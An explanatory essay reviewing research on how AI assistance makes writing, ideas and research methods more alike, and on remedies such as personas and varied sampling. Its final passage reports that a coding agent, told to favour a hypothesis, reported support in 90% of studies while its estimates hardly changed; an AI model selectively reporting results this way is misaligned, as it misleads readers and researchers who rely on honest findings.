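If an author in Asia and one in an English-speaking country used to write the same number of papers, these figures imply that the author in Asia would now write about 16% more on arXiv and 29% more on SSRN. But Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't establish that AI caused the increases. Someone who starts writing more papers for any reason is more likely to have one flagged, so a productive spell can look like an effect of AI. Names are also a rough guide to an author's native language.

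Researchers may now need less help from native speakers. *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (Ben-Zion, Cohen and Davidovitch, 2026) covers 109,393 articles in the journal *PLOS ONE*. Among articles whose first author worked outside the main English-speaking countries, the share with a co-author based in one fell from 17.8% to 12.2%. These researchers could have gained independence or lost useful contacts. The fall could also reflect a change in who publishes in the journal, because Asian institutions' share of these articles rose from 51% to 65% between 2022 and 2025. If Asian teams already had fewer such co-authors, the overall share would fall even if no team changed its habits.

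Better English doesn't remove reviewers' prejudice against authors from countries where English is less widely spoken. Stanford HAI's *How Language Bias Persists in Scientific Publishing Despite AI Tools* (2025) describes a study by Lepp and Smith of nearly 80,000 peer reviews from a computer science conference, which found that this bias weakened only slightly after ChatGPT's release. In interviews, reviewers said they had come to take words like "delve" as a sign that the author came from a non-English-speaking country. *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* found that teams from countries whose languages differ most from English moved furthest towards American style. It leaves open whether this is inclusion or a deeper dependence on one standard.

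### What polished prose used to tell readers

Good writing can be a sign of ability if able people need less effort than others to produce it. An employer who receives a carefully tailored application can then infer something about the applicant's ability, even if the job involves no writing.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured the value of tailoring an application on Freelancer.com, where people bid $30 to $250 for short coding jobs. Before language models became common, an application one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26. Afterwards, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) also found that AI made cover letters less informative to employers.

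Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without any written signal. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. More able workers tended to have higher costs, so they lost out when applicants could compete only on price. Average wages fell by 5%, while employers ended up about as well off as before because cheaper labour made up for weaker hires. The simulation removes the signal completely and holds everything else fixed, so it doesn't account for employers who respond by testing applicants.

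Weaker applicants may gain less in practice. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports field experiments in which AI improved their cover letters but didn't get them more interviews, because it mostly improved standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. The economist Bo Cowgill argues in Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that AI can even make differences in skill clearer under some conditions. This could happen if, for example, more skilled people get more out of the tool.

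Scientific prose has also lost some of its value as a signal. Kusumegi and colleagues scored the complexity of abstracts from sentence length and syllables per word. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The pattern also appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference.

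One explanation is that authors with weak results leave more of the writing to a model, and models write complex prose. Complex prose would then be a sign of heavy reliance on AI, and therefore of weak results. Whether or not this is right, editors who still treat complex prose as a sign of good work will make worse decisions. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may instead rely on an author's reputation or university, which would hurt many of the people whom AI has helped to publish.

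Style also influences AI reviewers. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 conference papers to sound more or less confident, or more or less like the work of a native speaker, while keeping the scientific content. Six models then reviewed the papers, and all six favoured the confident versions. Native-like wording had a much smaller effect that varied by model.

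However, the cautious versions changed the amount of hedging far more than the confident ones did. The originals had 1.5 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious versions 13.6. The result may show a penalty for very heavy hedging more than a reward for confidence. The non-native versions were also grammatical throughout, so the small effect is weak evidence of how these models treat papers with real language errors.

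### Dialects and the general reader

A writer whose style is already close to the model's loses almost nothing by converging. Suppose a Londoner always writes "outside", a Scottish writer uses "outwith" instead half the time, and the model never uses "outwith". If both writers move halfway towards the model, the Scottish writer's use of "outwith" falls to 25% and the Londoner's writing stays the same. Post-training widens this difference by making a model's rare phrasings even rarer.

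This is a good reason to expect minority dialects to lose the most, but direct evidence seems scarce. The closest experiments concern national varieties of English. In one, Indian writers' descriptions of Diwali lost religious detail. Writing in the standard language can also protect dialect speakers from prejudice, though perhaps not by much. Lepp cites research on American schools showing that students from racial minorities still faced bias after changing how they spoke or wrote.

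General readers may also lose. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models reshape the language of science*, analysed 21.36 million abstracts and found that in 2024 the words became longer and denser while the sentences became simpler. The change was larger among authors working in non-native English contexts. Models made the same changes when asked to polish 1,000 abstracts from 2020. Lin and colleagues suggest that this style helps these authors publish but moves scientific writing further from the language of newspapers and online discussion. They didn't test readers, and simpler sentences may partly make up for harder words.

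### Can a varied group beat an abler one?

Converging ideas could do more damage than converging styles, because a group whose members think alike may miss good solutions. Lu Hong and Scott Page made the best-known argument for this in 2004, claiming that a varied group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of individually more capable ones.

*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* describes a model in which the possible solutions lie around a circle and each has a random value. Every solver has a fixed set of step sizes and looks that many places ahead for a better solution. When one solver gets stuck, the next continues from the best solution so far. The group stops when nobody can improve on it.

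Suppose a group has reached a solution worth 70, and the only better one within reach, worth 90, is seven places ahead. Three strong solvers who check (1, 4, 9), (1, 4, 10) and (1, 5, 9) places ahead all miss it, but a weaker solver who checks seven places ahead finds it. The best solvers tend to check similar distances, so they get stuck at the same solutions. In Hong and Page's simulations, mixed groups of middling solvers did better than groups of top performers.

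Critics have mostly attacked the theorem that Hong and Page offered in support. According to The College Fix, the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* that it was incorrect. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, also finds serious inconsistencies and stresses that groups need ability.

The theorem also assumes much of its conclusion. It assumes that for every solution except the best, someone in the population can improve on it. A large enough random group will include all of these people, so it can't get stuck on an inferior solution. The group of top performers can, because it is in effect made up of copies of one person.

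The simulation results don't depend on the theorem, but they do require particular conditions. According to *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, random groups are more varied than expert groups when the problem has many false peaks and can be searched in many ways. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* notes that diversity tends to matter more than ability for estimating quantities, and less for hard technical problems.

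AI can make each person abler and the group less varied at the same time. Suppose ten people each try a different idea with a 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With AI, each idea has a 15% chance, but the ten people have only four different ideas between them. The chance that at least one works is then 1 − 0.85⁴, or 48%. They would need seven different ideas to do better than before. Each person is still more likely to succeed with AI, so nobody has a reason to give it up. (Dong and Yakura found a similar conflict, since AI ideas raised the ratings of individual metaphors while making the whole set less varied.)

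It isn't clear that AI has narrowed researchers' reading in this way. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted AI became 11.9% more likely to cite books, and that the works they cited were slightly newer and no more famous. This is evidence against the fear that AI steers everyone to the classics. But it describes the range of each author's references, and different authors could still end up citing the same works if a model recommended the same obscure books to all of them.

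De Rooij and Biskjaer interpret their meta-analysis as showing a gradual reorganisation of creative diversity rather than a loss of creativity. In their view, the outcome depends on the task, how people work with the model and the scale at which researchers look. The small average effect and the differences between tasks fit this interpretation, but the average effect was still a fall in diversity. To show that diversity has moved elsewhere, researchers would need to find where it has risen, such as in groups that see AI ideas alongside human ones.

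### Why writers may converge too much

The conflict between individual and group also arises for style. Thejaswi and colleagues extend their model of a shared assistant by letting each writer choose λ, the degree of conformity to the assistant's style. The choice depends on three weights:

- b is the reward for writing like the model, such as clarity and reviewers' approval.
- c is the cost of departing from one's own style.
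- θ (theta) is the value of being different from other writers.

Suppose the weights are the same for everyone, and each writer differs from the model in a way unrelated to how the others do. Each writer then does best with

λ = (b − θ) / (b − θ + c)

or with 0 if b is no larger than θ. But a difference between two writers benefits both of them. When one moves towards the model's style, the other loses some contrast too, and the first has no reason to take that into account. For the group as a whole, θ should count twice:

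λ = (b − 2θ) / (b − 2θ + c)

or 0 if b is no larger than 2θ. So if writers value being different at all, anyone who conforms does so more than is best for the group.

Thejaswi and colleagues define the price of monoculture as the diversity the group would have with the best λ for everyone, divided by the diversity it ends up with. They measure diversity by the squared distances between writers' styles. A value of 1 means individual choices don't reduce the group's diversity.

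The table uses b = 1.5 and θ = 1, so the group would do best if nobody conformed. The last column shows the average writer's welfare loss when the squared distance between each writer's own style and the model's is 2.

| Cost of departing from own style (c) | λ that writers choose | Price of monoculture | Welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 2.25 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 36 | 0.56 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 2,601 | 0.51 |

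The price is at most (1 + θ/c)², but it can grow without bound as c becomes tiny compared with θ. Writers with such a small c relative to θ like standing out from one another but have little attachment to their own habits, so a modest reward for conforming makes them give up nearly everything that distinguishes them. A huge price doesn't mean a huge loss of welfare, though, since in the table the welfare loss stays between about 0.4 and 0.6 while the price rises more than a thousandfold.

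If θ is 0, the two formulas for λ agree and convergence is simply useful standardisation. This is roughly true for the doctor looking for a dose. In other kinds of writing, the formulas may understate the problem because they leave out readers who enjoy variety but have no say in how anyone writes.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan found a similar conflict in 2021 with algorithms that rank job applicants. In their model, a shared algorithm can be more accurate than each firm's own judgment, so every firm gains by using it. But the firms can still hire worse people overall than if they had judged independently, because a good applicant whom the algorithm underrates has no second chance elsewhere. The harm comes from shared mistakes, whereas in the writing model it comes from lost contrast, even if the AI's style is excellent. Thejaswi and colleagues cite a 2026 proof that in certain matching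 markets, individual choices can reduce total welfare by at most a factor of two. The price of monoculture can still be unbounded because it measures diversity, not welfare.

The writing model may overestimate how much people lose by refusing to conform. In the model, they lose contrast as everyone else's quirks disappear, but a distinctive style might become more valuable as it becomes rarer. In *Labor market signals*, recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people. If readers reward such writing, the gain from conforming will shrink as more people conform, and convergence could stop well short of uniformity. But readers can only reward it if they recognise it, and they often can't tell when AI has edited a text.

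## What keeps AI-assisted writing diverse?

Texts stay most varied when people write the final version themselves. Having a person plan the text before a model writes it also helps. Using several models or personas can bring back some of the variety that a single model removes. Most of these remedies take more time or effort or reduce quality, and researchers have tested them almost entirely in short experiments.

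### Thinking before asking

In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people for reasons to support a health claim, such as that urine can make a jellyfish sting more painful. Half could use GPT-4 from the start. The others had to think of at least three reasons first.

People who thought first had ideas less like GPT-4's (a similarity score of 0.65, compared with 0.90) and felt more ownership of them. They also listed more reasons (5.6, compared with 3.9), though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.063). The task took them about two minutes longer.

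This is weak evidence about collective diversity, because Qin and colleagues compared each person's ideas only with the suggestions that person had received. The score also rises with the number of suggestions. Someone who got eight would score about 1.4 times as high as someone who got four, even if their ideas overlapped equally with each suggestion, and the two groups' scores differed by about that ratio. The metaphor experiment by Dong and Yakura is better evidence that people who commit to an idea first keep their ideas varied.

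Waiting to use a model can also hurt quality when time is short. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people under time pressure wrote better essays if they had a model from the start. For people with enough time, late access preserved performance best.

### Where should a person step in?

In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) passed stories along a chain of contributors. One planned the story, another wrote it, and two rounds of reviewing and revising followed. In four versions of the chain, people did one of these jobs and GPT-4 Turbo did the rest. The table shows how much stories on the same prompt differed (1 minus their average similarity).

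| Job done by people | Human contributions per story | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 6 | 0.53 |
| Revising | 2 | 0.40 |
| Planning | 1 | 0.36 |
| Writing | 1 | 0.28 |
| Reviewing | 2 | 0.21 |
| None | 0 | 0.19 |

The top and bottom rows seem to be averages over the draft and both revisions, while the others describe the final version.

Human revisers often cut or changed parts of the plot, whereas GPT-4 Turbo mostly reworded the existing text and added detail. Human comments made little difference because the model rarely acted on them. Two chains with no human help produced the same plot, in which a researcher treats a conscious AI as compensation for losing his daughter.

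Li and colleagues recommend human planning because it increased diversity while keeping creativity at the level of the all-AI stories. But the evidence on creativity is weak, because each of the four versions with human involvement had only about 24 stories. Final stories averaged 4.54 out of 7 for creativity when people revised them and 5.33 when people reviewed them, compared with 5.10 for all-AI stories. None of the four versions differed significantly from the all-AI stories, but with so few stories, the study could easily have missed a real loss of creativity.

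The model's settings may also have exaggerated the benefit of planning. The researchers used a low temperature and the same random seed throughout, which can make a model give nearly the same answer each time. If GPT-4 Turbo wrote almost identical plans for every story on the same prompt, people in the other jobs all started from the same plot. All-AI stories became more varied at a higher temperature with new seeds, though still less varied than human ones. The researchers didn't repeat the comparison of jobs with those settings.

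*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* suggests that diversity depends more on who writes the final text than on who supplies the ideas. People worked with Qwen3-235B to write very short stories and explain strange events, such as stars disappearing one by one. When the model suggested ideas and people wrote the text, the stories were almost as varied as unaided ones, and the explanations were more varied. Diversity was lower when people supplied the ideas and the model wrote the text.

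This seems to conflict with the evidence that AI ideas make people's work more alike. But the study measured similarity with embeddings, so texts by one model may score as similar partly because of their wording. Participants could also ask for new ideas at any time, so they probably didn't all see the same ones.

Raters preferred texts that people drafted and the model finished over texts produced the other way around. But drafting took people almost as long as writing without AI, while finishing a model's draft was quicker.

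### Questions and criticism

A model can ask questions or criticise a draft without supplying any text. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people's ideas became more varied after a model asked them questions. Results were mixed when a model made suggestions, perhaps because some people simply adopted the suggestions.

Criticism from an AI assistant can still make writers' ideas more alike. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) analysed essays by 247 people who wrote with no AI, one assistant or two. The assistants, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, commented on the essays in at most 50 words at a time. With one assistant, the average similarity between key points on the same topic rose from 0.735 to 0.748 (p = 0.033). If an assistant tells every writer to consider the cost of a proposal, many of them will add a paragraph about cost.

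Limiting what a model may change probably helps keep writing diverse, since requests to correct only the grammar leave most of a draft unchanged. Limiting how often people can use a model may matter less. In the small study *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026), six of the eight people with unlimited access still began the essay themselves.

### Two assistants instead of one

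In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, ideas were about as varied with two assistants as with none (an average similarity of 0.737). The assistants had different roles. For an opinion essay, one raised counterarguments and the other commented on logic and evidence.

Essay quality rose by 0.23 points on a five-point scale with two assistants and by 0.33 with one. GPT-5.2 scored the essays and may have favoured those that followed its own advice, although its scores agreed fairly well with those of two human raters.

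The result is promising but uncertain, because the difference in similarity between one assistant and two could be chance (p = 0.065). It also isn't clear what helped, since using two assistants added both a second model and specialised roles. Writers with one assistant were randomly assigned Claude or GPT-5.2, and their ideas still became more alike even though the group used two companies' models.

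People with two assistants were more likely to feel overwhelmed or confused, and they found the help less useful. Their ideas may have stayed varied partly because they ignored more of the advice. The chat logs could show whether they did, but the researchers have not analysed them in detail.

*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* also tested a mixture of five models with various personas. This gave more diversity than Qwen alone in most settings. In several cases, diversity was highest when only some people used AI. The study explains this with a formula for the diversity of a population in which a share x uses an assistant:

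diversity = (1 − x)² D₀ + x² D₁ + 2x(1 − x) D₀₁

Suppose two unaided texts differ by 0.50 on average, two assisted texts by 0.45, and an unaided text and an assisted one by 0.55. Diversity, measured as the average difference between any two texts, rises from 0.50 to about 0.51 when half the population uses the assistant, but falls to 0.45 when everyone does. A developer who measured diversity soon after launch could therefore conclude that an assistant was harmless even though it would reduce diversity later.

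### Giving the model different personas

*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work by Meincke and others in which two kinds of prompt increased diversity the most. One told the model to adopt a persona (a character or point of view), such as Steve Jobs. The other had it draft short ideas and then make them bolder and more distinct.

Giving a model a persona rarely makes its ideas as varied as people's. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that personas and unusual constraints made a model's product ideas more varied, but the ideas still clustered, and people working without AI produced the most diverse ideas. When Li and colleagues gave their all-AI chains random personas, diversity rose above the ordinary all-AI level but stayed below the human level.

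These studies tested personas on text that models wrote alone. *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation* is closer to real use, because it extends Doshi and Hauser's experiment in which people wrote stories using ideas from an AI. The researchers used ten personas to generate 300 plots.

Personas help only if different users get different ones. If everyone asks for ideas in the style of Steve Jobs, the ideas may shift without becoming more varied. A service could assign personas at random, but some users would get a less suitable one.

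Diversity also depends on how many ideas come from each conversation. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* found that diversity fell sharply when each idea came from a separate conversation. A model that has just suggested a folding bicycle can avoid suggesting it again, but it has no record of what it suggested to other users. Tests that request a hundred ideas in one conversation may therefore overestimate how much variety a hundred users would get.

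### Tools that learn a writer's style

*PersonaMail* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents an email tool that asks about the recipient and the situation before it writes a draft. It also saves the user's edits, such as "don't be too humble", and offers to reuse them.

In a test with 16 people, users rated the tool's first drafts 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for drafts from an ordinary Gemini chat using the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. When users could reuse saved preferences, an email took about nine minutes instead of 15. However, everyone used the ordinary chat first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Yao and colleagues did not measure whether different users' emails became less alike, so the test does not show whether the tool preserves diversity.

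In theory, models that learn from each user preserve more differences between people, but they can also make each person's writing more repetitive. Suppose Ana apologises once in an email to a friend and three times in an email to her boss, while Ben apologises five and seven times. A tool that learned only their averages would make Ana apologise twice and Ben six times in every email. They would still differ by the same amount on average, but neither would adapt to the reader.

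PersonaMail partly avoids this problem by saving separate preferences for different recipients and situations. But Yao and colleagues warn that it could reinforce habits people might want to lose, such as apologising too much to senior colleagues, and suggest asking users from time to time whether they still want a saved preference.

Personalisation may also make people rely more on a model, as it did in the experiment by Zhang, Bu and Dhillon. A tool could therefore preserve people's voices while giving them all more of the same ideas.

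### Making the model itself more varied

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose asking a model for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each. Post-training favours typical answers, so a model asked for one joke tends to give the most typical one. If it is asked for a range of jokes, even a typical response has to include less common ones.

In creative writing tests, this way of prompting made the models' answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a plain request did. The fully trained Tulu 3 model's diversity score rose from 10.8% to about 30%, roughly two-thirds of the base model's score. Zhang, Yu and colleagues report larger gains in diversity for more capable models and no loss of factual accuracy or safety.

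People may lose some of this variety when they choose from the list. Suppose everyone gets the same five jokes. If they choose at random, two people will pick the same joke 20% of the time. If 80% of people choose the same favourite and the rest divide equally among the other four, two people will match 65% of the time. Ordinary software could instead draw one answer at random for each person. Asking the model to draw may work less well, since some models are bad at choosing evenly.

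Developers can also reward variety during training. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* cites a 2025 method by Chung, Padmakumar and others that gives more weight to good answers that differ from other answers to the same request. Their best model had only eight billion parameters, but its writing was about as diverse as a collection of human texts and similar in quality to GPT-4o's. They tested only the model's own writing, so it isn't known how much variety would remain after people chose from its suggestions.

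Grimmett reports that Sourati and colleagues want developers to include more real-world diversity in training data. This could help with viewpoints and dialects that are rare in current data, but probably not much if post-training then removes the variety.

### What do developers and lawmakers promise?

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks the model to be wary of promoting its own views and to encourage independent thinking. Anthropic reasons that a model that talks to so many people could influence society much more than one person could. The constitution also warns against flattening the world's diversity. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, tells them not to pursue their own agenda by steering users, including through selective emphasis.

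These are aims, and good behaviour in one conversation doesn't guarantee variety across millions. If an assistant gives everyone the same balanced summary of a debate, it doesn't push anyone towards a side, but everyone considers the same arguments. A model can also influence people without recommending anything, as the experiment by Rahman and colleagues showed. Researchers could test whether the assistants meet the companies' aims by comparing the range of opinions and arguments in essays written with and without them.

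Disclosure rules are meant to tell readers when a text is AI-generated, and labeling a text doesn't make it less like others. The European Union's AI Act requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This exempts much of the writing that people produce with a model. Disclosure might still discourage some people from using AI, since readers tend to trust disclosed AI text less.

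### Do research agents narrow the choice of methods?

AI agents can now carry out a whole statistical study, including the choice of method. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two agents whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 research teams had already studied with the same data. Claude Code, using Opus 4.7, and Codex, using GPT-5.5, each did the study 20 times, and the paper compares their results with those of 20 human teams.

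Claude Code ran about 53 analyses per study, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for the human teams. Both agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones. Codex's analyses were much more alike than those of Claude Code or the human teams. For each pair of analyses, Alizadeh and colleagues divided the number of choices the two shared by the number of distinct choices across both. The median was 0.70 for Codex and about 0.45 for both Claude Code and the human teams. Their conclusion that Codex matched the human teams' diversity of methods is therefore true only of the number of analyses.

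Claude Code's result doesn't rule out homogenization either. Each of its studies contained many different analyses, but 20 studies could all contain much the same ones. Comparing whole studies would show whether they did. However, every study began from the same prompt, and real researchers would give an agent more varied instructions.

Both agents narrowed the choice of countries. Half of Claude Code's studies and 30% of Codex's used the same 13 countries as an earlier paper, compared with 25% of the human teams' studies. Only 10% of Claude Code's studies and 5% of Codex's included Eastern Europe, compared with 25% of the human teams'. If most researchers relied on these agents, they might all miss a pattern that appears only in Eastern Europe.

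Varied methods also don't guarantee independent conclusions. When the researchers told Claude Code to select results that favoured the hypothesis, the share of its studies that reported support rose from 10% to 90%, although its estimates hardly changed. Twelve of the 20 studies run with that instruction had no rule for what would count as support, and at least ten of those twelve reported support. Journals could require researchers to set such a rule before an agent sees the data. The agent could still try many methods but couldn't choose its conclusion afterwards.
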